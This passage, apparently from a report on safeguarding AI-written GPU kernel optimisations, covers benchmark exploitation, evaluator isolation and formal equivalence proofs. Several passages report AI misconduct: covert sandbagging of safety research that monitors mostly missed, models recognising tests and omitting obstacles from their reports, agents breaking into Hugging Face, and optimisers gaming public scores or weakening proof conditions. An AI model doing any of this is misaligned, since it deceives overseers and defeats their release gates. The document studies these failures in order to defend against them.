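Stricter tests can remove an apparent gain. In *KernelBench-Verified*, the best model's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88 times the speed of PyTorch, so its kernels were on average slower than PyTorch's. Most of the drop came from correcting the baseline, which had run with a common hardware feature switched off. Tests on hidden inputs affected 11.6% of the problems.

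*SpecBench* (2026), whose tasks include 43 kernels, counts a change as exploitation if it improves the public score but not a private one. An operator can easily compare gains on visible and held-back data in the same way. However, this definition doesn't distinguish exploitation from luck, since a worthless patch with a lucky timing measurement would also improve only the public score.

These studies concern the kind of code that serving systems run, but they all took place in benchmarks or training. None shows an optimiser getting an exploit past a company's release gates and into production.

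In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, covertly did worse work on some safety research. This is only an analogy for an optimiser that has learned to pass its tests. According to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented coding tasks as safety research, and about 16% when it presented matching tasks as capabilities work. OpenAI's monitors missed most of the underperformance, and the company found no evidence that the model was acting strategically.

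IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, says the gap grew from almost nothing to six percentage points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards. In certain tests, one automatic grader favoured covertly weak work over both an open refusal and a complete answer, but OpenAI couldn't establish whether this caused the problem.

If an optimiser quietly did poor work on its patches, its operator would mostly lose some savings. The danger is greater if an AI model does poor work when writing the tests or reviewing the patches, because the release gates would then be weaker than they look. An operator can check for this by planting known faults and counting how many the tests catch.

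### Keeping the optimiser away from the evaluator

The optimiser should not be able to change the evaluator, the software that tests and times candidates. It should not be able to read it either, because the code shows which inputs the gate tries and how much error it tolerates. In DODO, the agent that changes the code can't edit the benchmark but can still read it, which helps it find good optimisations. An operator who allows read access needs a second evaluation that the optimiser never sees.

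The candidate's own code must not reach the evaluator either. The evaluator should run each candidate in a separate process and keep the timer and reference answers outside that process. Adding strong isolation late can delay other work. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that the company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

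The operator needs to replace the held-back traffic regularly. A busy service produces new requests constantly, so it is possible to collect a fresh set for each release and give the old set to the optimiser as ordinary tests. This also keeps the tests up to date as users' behaviour changes.

Patches should be small and run with as few permissions as possible. A four-line change leaves little room for unexpected behaviour. A sandbox such as Unicron's also supports the assumption that a fault behaves the same in testing as in production. A function that can read only its input, with no access to the clock, network or machine name, can't treat a copied request differently from a live one. The operator also has to clear any memory the function keeps between requests and release the exact compiled file that passed the tests.

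The optimiser may behave differently when it expects a test. The study *why do models task game* found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro exploited a task depended partly on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability. According to OpenAI's November report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and more often omitted known obstacles when reporting its work. Neither source studied optimisation patches. But if an optimiser did behave this way, its record in trials would be weak evidence about its later patches, so the operator should test every patch rather than rely on that record.

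### Proving that two kernels are equivalent

A proof of equivalence covers every input within its scope, so it doesn't matter whether a fault is accidental or how the optimiser was trained. Compiler researchers have long used a related method called translation validation, in which they check that each program a compiler produces matches the original, rather than proving that the compiler always works. This method also suits an AI optimiser, because nobody can prove that a language model always writes correct code.

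*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents Volta, a checker that needs no information about how a kernel was written. Volta runs the reference kernel and the optimised kernel with symbols in place of numbers, which gives a formula for each output. It then tries to prove that the two kernels' formulas are equal.

For example, a step called softmax turns scores into proportions. With two scores, x and y, the reference kernel calculates the first proportion as

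e^x ÷ (e^x + e^y)

A more numerically stable kernel first subtracts the larger score, M:

e^(x−M) ÷ (e^(x−M) + e^(y−M))

Multiplying the top and bottom of the second formula by e^M gives the first, so the two kernels are equivalent in exact arithmetic.

A kernel runs thousands of threads, or parallel strands of work, which can finish in different orders. Volta checks kernels for data races, where one thread writes a value while another reads or writes it and nothing fixes the order. Driscoll and colleagues proved that if Volta finds no race or deadlock in one order, every order gives the same formulas. Volta checked convolution, matrix multiplication and attention kernels in under three minutes each. Array sizes must be known in advance, so a service that uses many sizes would need many checks.

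*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to write the proofs and the proof checker Lean to verify them. Lean rejects incorrect proofs, so nobody has to trust the agent that wrote them. This protection works only if the agent does not choose what to prove. In LARK, fixed definitions and the task's specification determine the statement to be proved. One agent does translate the PyTorch reference into Lean, but it does so without seeing the kernel, and people can inspect and test the translation in advance.

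The team tried LARK on ten kernels adapted from open-source projects, including the inference engines vLLM and SGLang. It proved nine correct and found a data race in the tenth. That race was harmless because the kernel discarded the value it read, but LARK rejects all races. LARK also rejected all 42 kernels to which the team had deliberately added an error.

The nine proofs are limited because they apply to modified versions of the kernels. The team made small changes to fit the kernels into LARK, and in nine of the ten, at least one change affected the kernel's meaning, such as treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one. LARK also does not accept kernels that use asynchronous operations, which let a chip move data while it calculates and are common in the fastest recent kernels.

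Volta and LARK use exact arithmetic, so they can't detect rounding errors. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) describes a system that instead reasons about 32-bit floating-point numbers. With Claude Opus 5, it proved equivalence for all 30 basic kernels tested, and also proved 22 of them free of races and unsafe memory access. With GPT‑5.6 Terra, the figures were 18 and 11.

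This approach found faults that ordinary tests would probably miss. In all five attempts at softmax, GPT‑5.6 Terra wrote a kernel that could ignore a NaN, the value that marks an invalid result, where the reference would have passed it on. In a serving system, a NaN may be the only visible sign of an earlier fault, so ignoring it could hide the fault.

| System | What it has verified | Arithmetic | Main gaps |
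|---|---|---|---|
| Volta (Driscoll and colleagues) | Convolution, matrix multiplication and attention kernels | Exact | Rounding, sizes not fixed in advance, some asynchronous operations |
| LARK (Zhang and colleagues) | 9 of 10 adapted production kernels | Exact | Rounding, overflow, writes outside the expected memory, asynchronous operations |
| Browne and colleagues' system | 30 basic kernels | 32-bit floating-point | Reordered sums; relies on a simplified, one-step-at-a-time version of each kernel |

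The floating-point proofs treat the order of additions as part of the specification, but most fast kernels change that order. The best available approach for these kernels combines a proof in exact arithmetic with a separate test of rounding, such as Ekka's error ratio. The proof would rule out a kernel that skips work on unusual inputs, and the ratio would check whether the kernel's rounding is normal on the inputs tested.

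An optimiser rewarded for finishing proofs could also learn to make them too easy. In Browne and colleagues' system, the model that writes the kernel also writes the conditions under which the kernel is safe. The researchers tell the model to keep those conditions as weak as possible but can't guarantee that it does. A proof that holds only for arrays of one size is useless if the service uses other sizes, so the operator should set the conditions or check them against real calls.

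### Are ordinary bugs the bigger problem?

These precautions may address a rare problem. Anthropic's faults in 2025 came from a routing error, a wrong setting and a compiler bug, and none of them required an optimiser that had learned to exploit tests. Even in *KernelBench-Verified*, people's choice of baseline distorted the results more than the models' shortcuts did. Each additional gate also delays useful patches and can reject good ones. LARK, for example, failed to prove some correct kernels because its agents ran out of attempts or money.

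Ordinary bugs are probably more common than exploits of the tests among the patches an optimiser proposes. They may not be more common among the patches that reach users, because the gates are much better at catching them. Suppose that out of 100,000 patches, 1,000 contain ordinary bugs and 100 exploit the tests. If the gates catch 95% of the ordinary bugs but only half of the exploits, 50 of each will reach users.

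Several of the precautions are worth having even if no optimiser ever exploits a production gate, because they also catch ordinary bugs and take little effort. Timing the winning patch again takes minutes, testing on fresh traffic exposes mistakes as well as exploits, and a sandbox limits the damage from both.

Requiring a proof for every patch is harder to justify. LARK's nine successful proofs on production kernels each used between 62 million and 529 million input tokens. At an illustrative price of $1 per million, that is about $60 to $530 per kernel, before the cost of output tokens and engineers' time. The most expensive of these proofs would use up about four days of savings from a kernel that saves $50,000 a year, but more than a year of savings from a patch that saves $500 a year. An operator should therefore reserve proofs for heavily used kernels and for code where a silent error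 would do serious harm.
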